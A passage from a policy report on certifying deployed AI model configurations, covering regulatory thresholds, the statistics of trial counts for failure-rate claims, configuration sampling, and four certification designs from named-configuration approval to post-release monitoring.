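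That rule covers heavy retraining but not most of the changes described in this report. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits takes almost no training, and writing a new system prompt or scaffold takes none. A host could therefore change a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points and stay far below the threshold. The original developer might not know about the change, particularly if the weights are public.

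In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary, so no system has to pass a test under it. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to deployment, and document how far the results generalise. It doesn't specify how similar the conditions should be. NIST's draft guide to benchmark tests covers how to run and report them.

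### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials of one configuration and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the configuration fails at most about 1% of the time. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

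The trials have to be drawn independently from the kind of request the claim is about. Running one prompt 300 times shows only how the model responds to that prompt, and running 300 prompts about weapons provides little evidence of how it responds to users with delusions.

Suppose a deployment stack has five layers with three options each. That makes 3⁵, or 243, configurations, and running 300 trials of each would take 72,900 trials. This is feasible for short questions, since Gringras scored 60,112 responses in one study, but it would be very expensive for agents that work for hours on each task. The seven layers in the first section's table would make 2,187 configurations and require 656,100 trials. Real layers also have more than three options, and the number of possible system prompts has no practical limit.

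Testing many configurations also makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. If all 243 failed exactly 1% of the time, about 12 of them would complete 300 trials without a failure. To be 95% confident that no configuration with a failure rate of 1% or more passes, a tester would need about 845 trials of each, or roughly 205,000 in total.

If the layers' effects simply added up, a developer would need only 11 configurations, a baseline and one for each of the ten alternative options, or 3,300 trials. However, a scaffold's effect can differ greatly between models, as it did in Gringras's experiments, and other layers may interact in the same way. The developer would have to test some combinations to find out.

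Testers can check a random sample of configurations instead of all of them. If 5% of the configurations in use would fail a test, the probability that 59 random ones all pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if all 59 pass, the testers can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the configurations in use would fail. At 300 trials each, this takes 17,700 trials, about a quarter of the number needed to test all 243 configurations. The sample size would be the same for a million configurations. If one of the 59 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 8%.

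Random sampling, however, requires a list of the configurations in use. A company can make one for its own products, but nobody has one for an open-weight model that runs on dozens of hosts. Such a list would be hard to compile because, as Abraham and Bucknall found, version records are missing. It would also go out of date whenever a host changed its configuration. Testing 59 hosts that volunteer would not replace a random sample, because hosts that compromise on quality are less likely to volunteer.

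A good list of configurations would include how many people use each one. A plain random sample gives a service with ten users the same weight as one with ten million. If testers choose configurations in proportion to their traffic, they can make the more useful claim that at most 5% of requests go to configurations that would fail.

Even then, the result provides little evidence about rare and severe failures. Five per cent of requests could still be going to faulty configurations. Among the configurations that pass, a failure rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million requests a day. Testers would need about three million trials of each configuration, without a single failure, to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million requests.

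### Four designs for certification

The table compares four ways regulators, developers and customers could use these tests. The costs assume short chat requests, and agents would cost much more.

| Design | Main cost | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Approve named configurations | 300 trials for each, or more for rare failures | This configuration fails on at most about 1% of requests like these |
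| Test each build against a reference | About 5,400 paired prompts per build | The build's refusal rate is within 2 pp of the reference's |
| Require hosts to pass conformance tests | Perhaps a few thousand requests per host, repeated regularly | The host ran the model properly on the days of the test |
| Monitor in use | Grading real answers for as long as the service runs | Users met a given kind of failure about this often |

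Approving named configurations is closest to what the FDA did and supports the most specific claim, but approval is slow compared with how often AI products change. Apple waited nine months for a decision. In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes within about six weeks that made Claude Code worse. If every change needed a new approval, companies would either stop improving their products or ignore the scheme.

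A change plan can help with this. A developer could get advance approval for any new system prompt that passes a fixed set of tests, for example, and return to the regulator only for larger changes. Approval might also be worth the effort for a few configurations that serve most users, even if thousands of others remain unapproved. Approval would still suit a stable product, such as an AI system inside a medical device, better than a chatbot that changes every week.

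Comparing each build with a tested reference takes less work, because the test needs to detect only a difference. Kaya's results imply that 1,600 paired prompts are enough to measure a shift to within 2 percentage points. If the margin is also 2 points, though, a build with no real difference would pass only if the measured difference were exactly zero. Testers need about 5,400 prompts to give such a build a 90% chance of passing.

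Small differences can also add up. If each of five successive builds is 2 points worse than the one before, every build might pass, but the last would be 10 points worse than the original. Developers can prevent this by comparing every build with the original, as Apple's plan does with the authorised version. The original then needs a full test, because a build can be equivalent to a dangerous model. The European Commission's Code similarly reduces duties for "similarly safe or safer" models, and it requires developers to justify their choice of reference model.

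Conformance tests make hosts responsible for setting up a model correctly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, published one such test, K2 Vendor Verifier, in 2025. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other hosts, then checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether the calls follow the required format. A host that has set up the model badly can then find and fix the fault, as Microsoft did after Artificial Analysis published its scores for gpt-oss-120b.

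Moonshot has an interest in the result because it competes with these hosts and its own service is the standard of comparison. Publishing the test helps because others can run it. A more serious problem is that a dishonest host could recognise the test requests and send them to a better copy of the model. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts, changing the prompts and testing without notice. For open-weight models, they can also compare the exact tokens using a method such as DiFR.

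However, making tool calls correctly doesn't show that a host's answers are safe. A host could pass Moonshot's test and still lack the filter that the developer used during its safety tests. Adding harmful and harmless prompts to the conformance test would check for this at little extra cost. It is less clear who could force hosts to take the test, since anyone can download open weights. Large customers and marketplaces that route requests between hosts are probably best placed to require hosts to pass.

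Of these designs, only monitoring covers the configurations people actually use without needing a list of them. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, including within any products they run themselves. It suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults and logs that protect privacy. Developers must also report serious incidents within a set time of learning that their model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

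People may already have been harmed by the time monitoring detects a failure. A gradual release limits this harm. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, a company that grades the first 300,000 before expanding the release has a 95% chance of encountering at least one. If its grading model recognises only half of such failures, it needs to grade 600,000 answers for the same chance of detecting one. For a failure that could kill many people, even one case is too many, so monitoring can't replace tests of what the model can do.

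Monitoring also finds only what the company looks for, as OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update showed. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a private computer. The developer's last chance to test such a model is before releasing the weights, so the test should include the changes users are likely to make, such as quantising it or removing its safeguards.
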